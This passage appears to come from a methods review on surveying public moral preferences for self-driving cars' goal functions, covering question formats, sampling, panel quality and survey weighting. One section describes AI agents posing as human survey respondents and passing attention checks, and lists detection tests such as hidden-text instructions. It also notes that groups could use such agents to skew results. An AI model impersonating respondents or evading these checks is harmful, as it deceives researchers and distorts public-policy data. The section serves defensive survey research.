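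*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) screens bots out of the Moral Machine data and keeps only people with 100 to 500 answers. This gives more reliable weights for each person, but the average visitor gave only about 17 answers, so the filter selects the keenest people from a group that was already keen. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits 24 weights to each country's answers and treats the country as a single voter, which hides all disagreement within it.

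Researchers have also used the nine effects to evaluate language models. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) measured how far the effects of 75 model configurations were from the human ones and found that larger models came closer. Takemoto notes that the human figures mostly reflect Western respondents. They also reflect the site's choice of which groups to set against each other, so a model that matches them has not necessarily learned how much people think each attribute should count.

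None of this reuse tests the ranking on people who did not visit the site. Some support for the preference for the young comes from a very different method. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), participants drove a virtual car and had to hit one of two figures. They tended to spare children over adults and adults over the elderly. But like the Moral Machine's visitors, they had to choose whom to hit and could not tell the car to ignore age. *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) added that option in a survey of about 2,350 Americans and Britons.

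## Comparisons of how a scenario is shown and what answers are allowed

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not tell the car to ignore an attribute. To find out how much this matters, Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked Americans and Britons eight policy questions, one per attribute. The respondents roughly matched their countries' populations in age, gender and ethnicity. About half, chosen at random, had to choose between two policies, such as a car that kills men to save women and a car that does the reverse. The others could also answer that the car should treat men and women equally.

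Of the respondents who had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7 percent saved women, but 97.9 percent of those who could also choose equal treatment did so. About 80 percent wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer for every attribute except the number of lives.

These results are compatible, because people can strongly prefer one outcome in a tie and still not want a car to break ties that way. But a logit model measures only the strength of the preference. A split of 87.7 to 12.3 gives a coefficient of 1.96, larger than any penalty in the Utrecht team's critical model, even though almost nobody wanted the car to act on that preference.

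Even the forced answers depended on the type of question. In most countries, Moral Machine visitors saved women in only 50 to 65 percent of dilemmas. Both the samples and the tasks differ. A policy question about gender gives people only gender to consider, while a Moral Machine drawing also shows who is crossing illegally and whether the car must swerve.

### The wording of the third answer

In the Moral Machine team's reply, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) point out that the word "kill" appears in the first two answers but not in the third, which makes equal treatment sound harmless. An equally accurate version of the third answer would have the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

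Bigman and Gray had partly tested this. In their second study, with 843 Americans, the third answer was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6 percent), fitness (88.8 percent) and social status (84.7 percent). But Awad and colleagues calculate that support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. The most common answer on legality changed, with 53.1 percent now preferring to spare people who obey the law. The second study used a different online panel and no Britons, so the wording may not explain the whole drop. Still, designers do want to use legality, and the wording of the third answer seems to have determined whether most people wanted it to count.

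A third study asked 993 Americans to choose between two cars. The first car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of people, while the second car's also depended on age, gender and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9 percent. This is little evidence about any single attribute, because a person who wanted to favour children but not the rich would also have had to reject the second car.

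Awad and colleagues also argue that visitors who objected to using age could have ignored it and decided on other grounds, and that age would have come last in the ranking if millions had done so. That is true, but nobody told visitors that they could vote for equality this way.

The team's better evidence comes from a page that visitors could open after their 13 dilemmas. It had a slider for each of the nine attributes, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The age slider, for example, had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the most common position was off the midpoint for species, number, age and legality. It was at the midpoint for gender, fitness, swerving and passengers against pedestrians, where the forced choices had also shown weak preferences. The sliders and dilemmas clearly conflicted only on social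 status, where visitors had favoured people of higher status in the dilemmas but most often set the slider to the midpoint.

The two teams agree about status and gender but disagree about age. Both methods steer people towards a particular answer. Each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's own forced choices, so visitors who moved it only a little largely repeated those choices. Bigman and Gray's first wording steered people in the opposite direction. A slider with a random starting point and a labelled midpoint would avoid both problems.

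### Drawings and animations

The way a survey shows the scene can also change the answers. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, compared two groups of students who rated the same ten attributes in the same 22 scenarios. In one group, 103 students saw black-and-white schematic drawings, while in the other, 101 students saw 3D colour animations from two camera positions, above the car and behind the pedestrian. Both groups also read a short description.

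| Attribute | Critical, drawings | Critical, animations | Non-critical, drawings | Non-critical, animations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.54 | 4.63 | 3.58 | 3.77 |
| Moral responsibility | 3.12 | 3.55 | 2.92 | 3.23 |
| Fair innings | 3.11 | 3.01 | 2.63 | 2.52 |
| Legality | 2.46 | 2.83 | 3.08 | 3.15 |
| Preservation of the car | 2.01 | 2.34 | 3.81 | 3.11 |

The largest difference is in preservation of the car when lives are not at stake. In the scenario designed to test it, people who saw the drawing rated the car's preservation above physical harm (3.81 to 2.66), while people who saw the animation rated it below (3.11 to 3.38). Any formula that turns ranks into weights would give these two groups opposite priorities.

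Gros and colleagues conclude that animations make people more utilitarian, meaning more concerned with minimising harm. The critical scenarios don't support this conclusion well. People who saw animations gave higher ratings to most attributes, including the victim's responsibility, legality and the car's preservation. Physical harm's share of all the points fell slightly, from 15.8 to 15.4 percent.

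It is also unclear whether the animations caused the differences. The team studied the two groups about a year apart and did not assign people to them at random. The animation group had 32 people with a master's degree and the drawings group had 15. The formats differ in colour, depth, detail and movement, and Gros and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of these features.

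Some of the significance tests also overstate the evidence. The test statistic for physical harm is far too large for about 100 ratings per group, so the test must have treated each person's ratings of up to 11 scenarios as if they came from different people. If one person's ratings correlate at 0.5, eleven of them carry about as much information as two independent ones, and a p-value of 0.005 becomes roughly 0.25. This problem does not affect preservation of the car or moral responsibility, which had one scenario each per condition. After correction for 20 comparisons, the result for preservation of the car (p < 0.0001) remains significant, but the result for moral responsibility (p < 0.02) does not.

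The drawings group is almost certainly the sample from the earlier rating study with three people added. Gros and colleagues reported 46 women and 50 men in that study, 73 of them aged 18 to 24. The drawings group has 47 women and 52 men, also with 73 aged 18 to 24. The means in the two papers differ by at most 0.04, except for physical harm, which the later paper seems to average over scenarios instead of taking the highest score. The drawings results therefore don't count as a separate confirmation of the first study.

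### Scenes that people misread

After each scenario, participants said whether they thought it was critical. Both groups usually recognised critical scenarios (83 percent with drawings, 81 percent with animations). But 40 percent of the answers about drawings and 50 percent of those about animations failed to identify a non-critical scenario as non-critical. Gros and colleagues suggest that movement makes a scenario look more dangerous.

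This complicates a goal function with separate weights for critical and non-critical situations, because many of the "non-critical" ratings came from people who thought someone was in danger. It could also explain part of the drop in the rating for preserving the car. If an extra 10 percent of people saw danger and lowered their rating from about 3.8 to about 2.0, the average would fall by 0.18, about a quarter of the 0.70 drop. The share who misread that scene might have risen more than average, so the contribution could be larger.

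If the drawings group is the earlier sample, the comparison is also weak because the two groups may have answered different questions. Participants in the earlier study decided for themselves what "critical" meant, while the question quoted in the later paper defines it as a high probability of harm.

A survey can avoid much of this by stating the probability and severity of injury in every scenario and then asking respondents to repeat them. Analysts can fit the weights with and without the respondents who repeated them incorrectly.

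### The same stories in text and video

A randomised comparison found even larger differences. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) presented 457 professional ethicists with two everyday stories, one about a parent driving a child to school and one about a man taking a cat to the vet. Some read the stories and others watched them as computer-generated clips. The team varied whether the driver was kind or cruel, obeyed or broke a traffic rule, and arrived safely or had a minor collision, and participants rated the driver's conduct from 1 to 10. The table shows how much each change raised or lowered the rating.

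| Change in the story | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Kind instead of cruel driver | +1.06 | +3.72 |
| Rule obeyed instead of broken | −1.37 | +1.66 |
| No collision instead of a minor one | +1.97 | +0.13 |

A goal function would reward a car for breaking traffic rules if it were fitted to the text answers, but for obeying them if it were fitted to the video answers. Averaging the results from the two formats would give a rule effect of only 0.14, which describes neither group.

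The negative effect in the text version may not be reliable. In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) had given similar written stories to 274 philosophers, who judged obeying the rules more favourably than breaking them. Cecchini and colleagues have no firm explanation for the reversal, but they suspect that readers saw the violations as trivial next to the rest of the story. The clips also opened with striking scenes of cruelty, which may have drawn attention away from the collision.

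The drivers in these stories were human, and a driver's cruelty has no direct counterpart in a self-driving car. But the results count against a general rule about how formats affect moral judgments. In the Utrecht dissertation, Gros concludes that immersive formats promote outcome-oriented reasoning, but in these results video almost erased the effect of the outcome. In a second study by Cecchini and colleagues, 146 students watched clips on a 360-degree screen, and avoiding a collision again raised the ratings, by 0.7 to 0.8 points. That study had different participants, more stories and no text version, so the screen may not explain the difference.

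### Virtual reality and time pressure

Virtual reality lets participants act inside the scene instead of judging it from outside. The most dramatic results come from the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a man into its path. *Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016) found that 10 percent of people endorsed pushing when they read about it, while 63.3 percent pushed in virtual reality. The readers were asked both whether pushing was acceptable and whether they would do it, and 10 percent endorsed it each time, so the difference between those questions does not explain the gap.

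Other gaps are smaller. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers, including a footbridge study with figures of 43 percent in virtual reality and 31 percent in text. Choices in virtual reality are also not always deliberate. In *Physical Presence during Moral Action in Immersive Virtual Reality*, some participants explained their choice as an error or an impulse, which nobody did in the version on paper.

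Traffic dilemmas seem less sensitive to format. Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure?*, ran two experiments, with 85 and 93 people, in which a car had to hit one of two obstacles. They separately varied the equipment (headset or desktop screen), the display (a realistic scene or words on a grey background) and the time available. Across all conditions, participants spared children about 90 percent of the time and elderly people about 10 percent. Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that the methods measure much the same thing.

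That conclusion is better supported for choices than for weights. In the second experiment, the realistic display raised the value of an elderly person by 4.6 on the logit scale. A shift of that size can be hard to see in lopsided choices, since it turns a 99.99 percent preference against the elderly person into a 99 percent one. It would matter a great deal if a car had to trade age against legality or the number of people. The first experiment found a smaller, uncertain shift in the same direction, but it had fewer pairs of humans because it included animals. Some participants took longer to tell elderly figures from other adults in the realistic scene, so the artwork may partly explain the shift. The comparison of headset and desktop was too imprecise to rule out sizeable effects on the weight of age.

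Severe time pressure, by contrast, made the effects smaller. When people had 1.2 to 1.6 seconds instead of about four, the advantage of children fell by 3.0, the disadvantage of elderly people by 2.5 and the advantage of women by about 1.0, though the last is uncertain. Each reduction is 36 to 38 percent of the average effect, a pattern that noisier answers would produce. A goal function based on the hurried answers would then rank these options in the same order as one based on the slower answers.

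When drivers in a simulator have too little time to react, their choices may depend more on how well they see than on what they value. Pucci and Gagliardi describe a study of 32 drivers who had two seconds to react in poor visibility. At least a third of those with a free lane beside them still hit five pedestrians.

Realistic scenes also leave participants to guess how severe a crash would be. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* reports that some participants thought the virtual car was too slow to kill anyone. They might hit a group of pedestrians rather than drive off a cliff because they expected only injuries. An analyst who coded that choice as preferring one's own life to several others would get the weight wrong. Text specifies the levels of an attribute better than pictures do, though pictures are better for showing where everyone is.

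### Passenger, pedestrian or observer

A survey also puts people in a role, even if it does not mention one. Mayer and colleagues (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, asked people to judge as either a pedestrian or the car's passenger. Those judging as pedestrians were more willing to sacrifice the passenger, and a second experiment found the same. Yet most people in both roles wanted the car to sacrifice its passenger to save two or more pedestrians. The role so changes the weight on a passenger's life, but not necessarily the decision when the numbers are unequal.

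Pucci and Gagliardi review a virtual-reality study in which participants felt more responsible and more upset when they drove than when they rode in a self-driving car, although only 15 people took part.

Gros and colleagues chose animations over virtual reality partly to keep participants as outside observers. They compare this position to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, the idea that people should choose rules without knowing which position they will occupy. An observer's view suits a rule meant for everyone, but observers still know whether they usually drive or walk. A more direct approach is to tell participants that they are equally likely to be anyone in the scene, and to compare their answers with those of people given a fixed role.

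### Fielding two versions

No format is clearly right, so a survey should measure how much its weights depend on the format. The Utrecht choice experiment described every option in words, and its published weights don't account for how this may have affected them.

The simplest remedy is to assign each participant at random to one of two versions during the same weeks. A survey can test two features at once by crossing them, for example by showing the scenario in words or as an animation, and with or without an equal-treatment answer. With 2,000 people, each of the four combinations would have 500, and the survey could still compare 1,000 people with 1,000 on each feature. The difference between two percentages would have a margin of error of at most about 4.4 points. Virtual reality is too expensive for most large surveys, but a random subsample could use it.

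The scenarios also need to divide opinion, or a change in a weight will hardly show. For this reason, Kallioinen and colleagues (2019) chose morally ambiguous scenarios for their study of viewpoints in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*.

Analysts should then fit the weights separately for each version and compare their ratios. Equal-treatment answers need their own line in the results, because a person who refuses to use age has not given it a small weight in the same sense as someone who trades it off. For each attribute, the report should give both weights and the standard error of their difference:

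SE(w₁ − w₂) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Suppose the text version gives harm a weight of 0.70 and the animated version gives 0.80, each with a standard error of 0.02. The difference of 0.10 is about 3.5 standard errors, too large to be chance. This difference would reverse the decision in the example of the car and the pavement. Applying both sets of weights to many scenarios would show how often they lead to different decisions, which is easier for a legislator to interpret than a difference between two coefficients.

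## How to draw and weight a diverse sample

Randomly assigning people to two versions of a survey measures the effect of the format, but not whether the respondents think like the rest of the country. In the original proposal, Gros asks for a sample that is both diverse, meaning it contains many kinds of people, and representative, meaning each kind counts in proportion to its share of the population.

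Surveying 100 people from each of a country's twelve provinces produces a diverse sample, but it gives small provinces as much influence as large ones. A random sample of 100 people gives everyone the same chance of being selected, but it has a 37 percent chance of missing a group that makes up 1 percent of the population. A diverse sample may be enough to find the relevant attributes, but setting their weights also requires each group to count in proportion to its share of the population.

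The survey team first defines the population and chooses a sampling frame, then sets strata and quotas. It translates and pilots the questionnaire, fields it, checks the quality of the answers, weights them and reports the error.

### The population and the sampling frame

The population is everyone whose values should count. For a car, a natural choice is the adult residents of the country where it will drive, because their legislature sets the rules, although this leaves out children and tourists, whom the car may also hit. The appointing authority should choose the population before the survey starts, since anyone who has seen the results could pick the population whose answers they prefer.

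The sampling frame is the list from which the team draws people, such as a population register or a postal address file. Every frame has gaps. An address file misses people without a home, and a web-only survey misses people who are offline. Recruiting through posters on a campus involves no frame, so the team can't calculate anyone's chance of selection.

### Probability panels and opt-in panels

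Many surveys now use online panels, whose members have agreed to answer questionnaires regularly. A probability panel recruits people at random, for example by mailing invitations to addresses picked at random from a list. An opt-in panel recruits volunteers through advertisements or websites that offer rewards.

Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports a large American comparison. In summer 2021, Pew asked the same questions of about 5,000 people from each of three probability panels and three opt-in sources. It weighted all six samples the same way and checked the results against government data on matters such as voting, health and work.

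| | Probability panels | Opt-in samples |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, all adults | 2.6 points | 5.8 points |
| Average error, ages 18–29 | 3.6 points | 11.2 points |
| Average error, Hispanic adults | 3.6 points | 10.8 points |
| Adults who said "yes" to at least 10 of 16 questions | 1–2% | 8% |

Much of the opt-in error seems to come from people who say yes to almost anything. They made up 15 percent of the adults under 30 and 19 percent of the Hispanic adults.

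In a choice experiment, careless answers shrink the logit coefficients. If 15 percent of young adults click at random, a coefficient of 1.10 falls to 0.91. An analyst comparing age groups might then conclude that young adults care less about red lights, when in fact more of them had not read the question.

The gap between probability and opt-in panels was much smaller in Slovenia. *Evaluating probability and nonprobability online panels* (Vehovar and Čehovin, 2026) compared 1,034 survey items with the results of large traditional surveys. It used relative bias, the error as a share of the benchmark figure, so an error of 2 points is 40 percent of a benchmark of 5 percent but only 4 percent of a benchmark of 50 percent. The median relative bias was 14 percent for the country's largest probability panel and 16 percent for its largest opt-in panel, compared with 12 and 29 percent in Pew's data.

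Members of both Slovenian panels were also less trusting, less religious and more politically active than people in the traditional surveys, and these differences were larger in the opt-in panel. They could well affect moral weights.

Estimates from probability panels can also be heavily biased. Ivanovska, Bosnjak and Vehovar (2026), in *Data Quality in Estimates from Probability-Based Online Panels*, pooled 44 studies and found an average relative bias of 23 percent. This bias was 19 percentage points higher for highly sensitive questions than for non-sensitive ones, and questions about whom a car should kill are arguably sensitive.

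In *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, Enns and Marshall (2026) argue that whether a sample is probability-based or opt-in no longer predicts its accuracy. They work for Verasight, a firm that runs both kinds of survey. Only 2 or 3 percent of the people invited to the most rigorous American probability surveys now take part, and those who do are unlikely to be typical. Before the 2020 presidential election, all 81 probability-based polls in one analysis overestimated Joe Biden's share of the vote. Enns and Marshall also object that Pew's opt-in samples used only simple quotas, although better methods exist.

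These are good reasons to check each panel's record, but volunteers are still not as good as a random sample on average. The Pew results for young and Hispanic adults make this a particular concern for a survey meant to represent a diverse population. A probability panel is the better default for the main survey, and an opt-in panel is adequate for trying out questions.

None of these comparisons tests the moral weights, because no census measures how much the public cares about legality. A team can only add a few questions for which the population figures are known, such as car ownership, and check how far its sample differs from them. Even a close match is weak evidence that the sample represents the public's values.

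### Strata, quotas and sample size

Strata are groups, such as regions or age bands, from which the team draws separate random samples so that none is missed by chance. Quotas set how many volunteers the team accepts from each group. For example, the survey might stay open to women over 65 until 90 have answered, but the first 90 to volunteer may be unusual for that group. For a car's goal function, useful strata include age, education, region, disability and whether people mainly drive, cycle or walk.

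For choice experiments, Orme (2019), in *Sample Size Issues for Conjoint Analysis*, gives a rule of thumb that is now usually known as Orme's rule:

n ≥ 500c / (ta)

Here n is the number of respondents, t the number of tasks each answers, a the number of options per task (leaving out "no choice"), and c the largest number of levels of any attribute. The goal is to show each level at least 500 times.

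The Utrecht choice experiment had four levels, two options and 24 tasks, so the rule requires 500 × 4 / (24 × 2), or about 42 people. The study's 87 participants would be enough for a single model of all the choices. But the team fitted separate models to critical and non-critical choices, and each participant answered only 9.6 critical tasks on average. By the same rule, the critical model needs about 104 people, more than the study had. Orme also regards 500 as a bare minimum and prefers 1,000, which would double the critical model's requirement to about 208.

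The rule takes no account of how many coefficients the model has. Assele, Meulders and Vandebroek, in *Sample size selection for discrete choice experiments using design features*, found that it often gives too small a sample, and that a revision by Tang and colleagues does better. For two options, the revised rule is

n ≥ I · K / (2t(1 − r))

where K is the number of coefficients, r is the expected share of "no choice" answers, and I is 500 for a general population or 100 for a specialised, more uniform one. With the 15 unknowns that affect the choice between the two actions in the critical model, and 3.4 percent refusals, this gives about 404 people from the public or 81 from a uniform group. By this standard, 87 participants were just about enough to describe students.

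A power calculation is more exact but needs estimates from a pilot. It finds the sample that would detect an effect of size β:

n > [(z₁ + z₂) · σ / β]²

Here σ is the standard error that a single respondent's answers would give. For the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, z₁ + z₂ is 1.96 + 0.84. The Utrecht coefficient for a child was −1.30, with a standard error of 0.66 from 87 people, so σ is about 0.66 × √87, or 6.2. The required sample for this one coefficient is therefore roughly 176 people. The real requirement is probably higher, because the published standard errors are probably too small. *The value of social interactions and incentives* reports a power calculation with a required sample of 1,481 people for a choice experiment on contact tracing in Singapore.

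No sample size makes up for having too few dilemmas, which was the critical model's other problem.

Comparing subgroups takes far more people than estimating a coefficient for the whole sample. If a sample of 1,000 gives a coefficient a standard error of 0.10, each half gives a standard error of about 0.14, and the difference between the halves has a standard error of 0.20. Reducing that to 0.10 takes 4,000 people. Differences between groups also tend to be smaller than the effects themselves. Detecting a difference half as large as the original effect, as reliably as 1,000 people detect that effect, takes 16,000 people.

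Orme recommends at least 200 people in each group to be compared. A proportional sample would need 4,000 people to include 200 from a group that makes up 5 percent of the population. It is cheaper to deliberately interview 200 people from that group and give each one less weight when estimating the result for the whole population.

### Translation and piloting

A translation has to preserve the meaning of each level as well as the words. For example, "crossing illegally" is a clear offence in some countries, but pedestrians in Britain may cross most roads wherever they like. Two translators can translate the survey independently and reconcile their versions, and a third can translate the result back to check for changes in meaning. If a level has no local equivalent, the team should replace it with a breach that local people consider about as serious, and should not compare the coefficient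 for that level between countries.

In the pilot, a few people from each stratum answer the questionnaire and explain aloud how they understood it. The ten people in the Utrecht team's pilot found it unrealistic that a death or severe injury would cause little psychological harm, so the team dropped such combinations. But people in a campus pilot are used to abstract tasks and small print, so a questionnaire for the public needs testing on people who left school early, older people and people who use a screen reader.

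A pilot also supplies rough coefficients for the efficient design and the power calculation. A simulation can then test whether the planned dilemmas recover known weights. In Utrecht, this would have exposed the shortage of critical choice sets before anyone took part.

### AI agents among the respondents

Once the survey is running, the team has to check that its respondents are people. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that completes online surveys by itself. The agent had a made-up age, income and education, a memory of its earlier answers, and software that imitated human reading times and typing mistakes. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which researchers use to catch careless respondents.

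Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI agents answering surveys on seven commercial platforms. They first tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who answered in person and on several AI agents, and kept the five that best distinguished the people from the agents. The table gives the share of respondents who failed at least one of the five.

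| Source | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| CloudResearch on Mechanical Turk | 41.0% |

A person who pastes in text or looks up an answer can also fail, so these figures are not counts of AI agents. A study by Andrew Gordon and colleagues found much less. They flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 providers, and about 16 percent of 400 from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Prolific, which sells survey samples, employs Gordon and paid for the study. Westwood objects that outsiders cannot check its detection tool.

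The two studies' findings are closer than they look. Zhang and colleagues' best single test, which analyses typing, flagged only 1.5 percent of the Prolific sample. Both studies found Mechanical Turk by far the worst platform, so the choice of platform matters a great deal. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), some of whom have ties to Prolific, rightly add in *Reply to Westwood* that passing one questionnaire is easier than staying in a managed panel, where an agent must build up a credible history under one identity.

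Even a modest share of agents in the sample could change a car's decision. In the car and pavement example, the decision flips at a harm weight of about 0.73. If people average 0.72 and agents 0.85, a sample with 10 percent agents averages 0.733.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar distortion in real data. They asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed the tests rated it 2.47 on average, while those who passed rated it 1.04. Some of the difference may reflect respondents' real views, since people who let an AI answer for them presumably see little wrong with it.

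The five useful tests rely on differences in behaviour rather than intelligence:

- One records typing speed, rhythm and pasting.
- Another, a reverse shibboleth, asks for something that a machine does easily and most people cannot.
- Two hide an instruction in transparent text, which an agent may read and obey but a person can't see.
- The last is reCAPTCHA, Google's bot detector.

Choice experiments record mostly clicks, so a team that wants to use the typing test must add an open question. Asking people to explain one of their choices would provide typing for the test and a record of their reasoning.

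An agent whose designer knew all the tests was never caught by the four it faced (the designer did not attempt reCAPTCHA, to avoid breaching web browsers' terms). Running it cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1, which Zhang and colleagues find reassuring. The cost deters people who fill in surveys for money, but a company or pressure group that wanted to shift a goal function would not be doing it for the $1. It could run 100 false respondents for $623, though it would also have to get them into the panel. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to keep changing their tests, since the tests' effectiveness depends largely on secrecy.

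People also use AI for part of a survey. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) found that 45 percent of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open question. Not all of them were using a language model, but many answers read as if they came from one. This could make written reasons, which made the Utrecht ratings interpretable, less reliable. Rilla and colleagues suggest blocking paste, asking for spoken answers or supervising sessions live, which is the most reliable and most expensive method.

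Random recruitment by post also offers some protection, because someone running a hundred agents cannot simply sign them all up. An invited person could still have an agent fill in the questionnaire. Enns and Marshall know of no studies of how often that happens.

Fraud by human respondents is also still a problem. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026) describes how the polling company YouGov had to disown a 2024 finding that young Britons were returning to church. YouGov had failed to switch on some of its quality controls, and fraudulent respondents had moved the key result by a few points. The client, the Bible Society, had no access to those systems and had relied on YouGov's assurances. A contract for a moral survey should therefore give the research team the raw quality records.

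### Simulated respondents

If a team simulated the whole sample with a language model to save money, the weights would depend on which model it chose. Xu, Sengar and colleagues (2025), in *Where is morality on wheels?*, gave five models from OpenAI and Mistral 13,122 dilemmas in which a car must hit either its passengers or pedestrians, and the models' preferences differed significantly.

Models also reproduce particular groups poorly. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes an earlier test, OpinionQA, that compared models' answers with polls of 60 American demographic groups. The answers differed substantially from those groups' views, and telling a model to answer as a member of a group helped only modestly. That test is a few years old and newer models may do better, but *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence*, a September 2026 review, still reports that simulated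 answers can vary less than human ones and concludes that they cannot replace human samples for estimating differences between subgroups.

Low variation especially harms minority views. Suppose 70 percent of a group would obey the law and 30 percent would break it to avoid an injury. If a model gives every simulated member the group's most likely answer, the split becomes 100 to 0, and the logit coefficient becomes infinite instead of 0.85.

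Westwood's agent showed some of this tendency, although Westwood designed it to produce believable individuals rather than an accurate population. None of its invented people under 30 owned a home. It also never endorsed two statements on a scale that measures a desire for chaos, which Westwood suspects is a result of its safety training. Researchers can't use a model to estimate how many people hold an objectionable opinion if the model never expresses that opinion.

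A model can match a population's average while misrepresenting every minority in it, so Takemoto's finding that larger models come closer to the Moral Machine's results does not show that they represent minorities correctly. The team would have to survey a minority to know whether a model represents its weights correctly. Simulated respondents are useful for finding confusing questions before a pilot, because a mistake at that stage does little harm.

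### Calculating survey weights

After removing bad answers, the team corrects the sample's proportions. A survey weight, written s here to distinguish it from an attribute weight w, sets how much each respondent counts. The simplest method is post-stratification, which divides the sample into cells and gives everyone in a cell

s = (cell's share of the population) / (cell's share of the sample)

Suppose 80 percent of 1,000 respondents are aged 18 to 24, as in the Utrecht choice experiment, but only 10 percent of the population is. Each young respondent gets a survey weight of 0.10/0.80 = 0.125, and each older one gets 0.90/0.20 = 4.5. If the mean harm weight is 0.8 among the young respondents and 0.7 among the others, the car mounts the pavement under the raw average of 0.78 but brakes in its lane under the weighted average of 0.71.

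The correction has a price, because 200 people now supply 90 percent of the result. Kish's formula, named after the statistician Leslie Kish, gives the size of an evenly weighted sample with the same precision:

n_eff = (Σs)² / Σs² = 1,000² / (800 × 0.125² + 200 × 4.5²) ≈ 246

The team paid for 1,000 interviews but got only the precision of about 246 interviews. Discarding young people until the proportions were right would have left 222, so the other 778 interviews added almost no precision. If individual harm weights have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is about 0.013. The average of 0.71 is then only 1.3 standard errors below the point where the car's decision changes.

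A planned imbalance can reduce the effective sample size much less. If a group makes up 5 percent of the population and the team makes it 20 percent of a sample of 1,000, the survey weights are 0.25 for the group and about 1.19 for everyone else. The effective sample size is about 877, and the team has 200 people from the group instead of 50.

Post-stratification becomes difficult when there are many cells. Two genders, six age bands, four levels of education and twelve regions make 576 cells, and a sample of 1,000 will leave many of them empty. Raking needs only the population totals for each characteristic. Suppose a sample is 40 percent women and 70 percent graduates, while the population is 50 percent women and 30 percent graduates. Raking first increases the women's weights and reduces the men's until the gender split matches the population. It then does the same for education, which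 changes the gender split again, so it repeats the two steps until both characteristics match. Raking does not control combinations of characteristics, so the weighted sample could still have too few women without degrees.

Multilevel regression with post-stratification takes a different route. A statistical model first estimates the average answer in every cell, using information from similar cells where respondents are scarce. The analyst then combines the estimates by population size:

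estimate = Σⱼ Nⱼ · θⱼ / Σⱼ Nⱼ

where Nⱼ is the number of people in cell j and θⱼ the model's estimate for them. This copes well with small cells, but it pulls unusual groups towards the average. Suppose four respondents from a small minority average a harm weight of 0.50, with a standard error of 0.10, while groups in general average 0.70 and vary by 0.05. The model's estimate for the minority is 0.66. A report that the minority "largely agrees" with everyone else would then mostly reflect the model's assumptions.

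When fitting the logit in a choice experiment, the analyst usually multiplies each person's contribution to the log-likelihood by their survey weight, s. The attribute weights then describe the population's choices instead of the sample's.

### What survey weights cannot fix

Weighting cannot make up for a group that is missing from the sample. The Utrecht choice experiment had nobody over 54, so the formula for that group's weight would divide by zero. A regression can fill the gap by assuming that the trend among younger people continues past 54, but the survey has no data to test that assumption.

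The team can at least calculate how much the absent group could change the population average. Suppose this group is 40 percent of the population and everyone else averages a harm weight of 0.70. If the absent group's average could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.80, the population average is between 0.66 and 0.74. The car's decision flips at a weight within that range, so the team cannot settle the decision from the survey.

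Survey weights also fail when the people who answer differ from the rest of their own group, and Enns and Marshall explain how weighting can then make an estimate worse. Suppose 40 percent of graduates and 40 percent of non-graduates think a car should never break a traffic rule. Non-graduates make up half the population but only a fifth of the sample. The graduates who answer are typical, but 60 percent of the non-graduates who answer hold the strict view, perhaps because people who care about rules are more willing to complete official-looking surveys. The unweighted estimate is 44 percent. Weighting by education raises it to 50 percent, further from the true 40 percent, because it gives more influence to the unrepresentative non-graduates.

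The sample data alone would not reveal this. *Pseudo Empirical Likelihood Inference for Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2025) makes the general point that correcting the bias of a volunteer sample requires outside information on the population. Such information exists for age and education but rarely for values. A team can partly make up for this by matching on characteristics more closely related to the survey's subject, such as religion, political views or how people travel, if a good official survey has measured them. It can also offer a larger reward to a random subsample of people who did not reply, and compare their choices with those of the other respondents.

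### Reporting the error

The usual margin of error covers only the chance variation from random sampling. According to the American Association for Public Opinion Research, whose guidance Langer quotes, reporting a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample is misleading. The association's code allows measures of precision for such samples only with a detailed description of the model used to calculate them.

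For a probability sample, the analyst can estimate the random error by repeatedly drawing respondents from the data with replacement, recalculating the survey weights and refitting the logit each time. Drawing respondents rather than individual choices accounts for the similarity among one person's answers. The published results should also include the response rate, the effective sample size, the errors on questions with known answers, and the attribute weights under two or three reasonable weighting schemes.

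Bias and random error combine as

total error = √(bias² + SE²)

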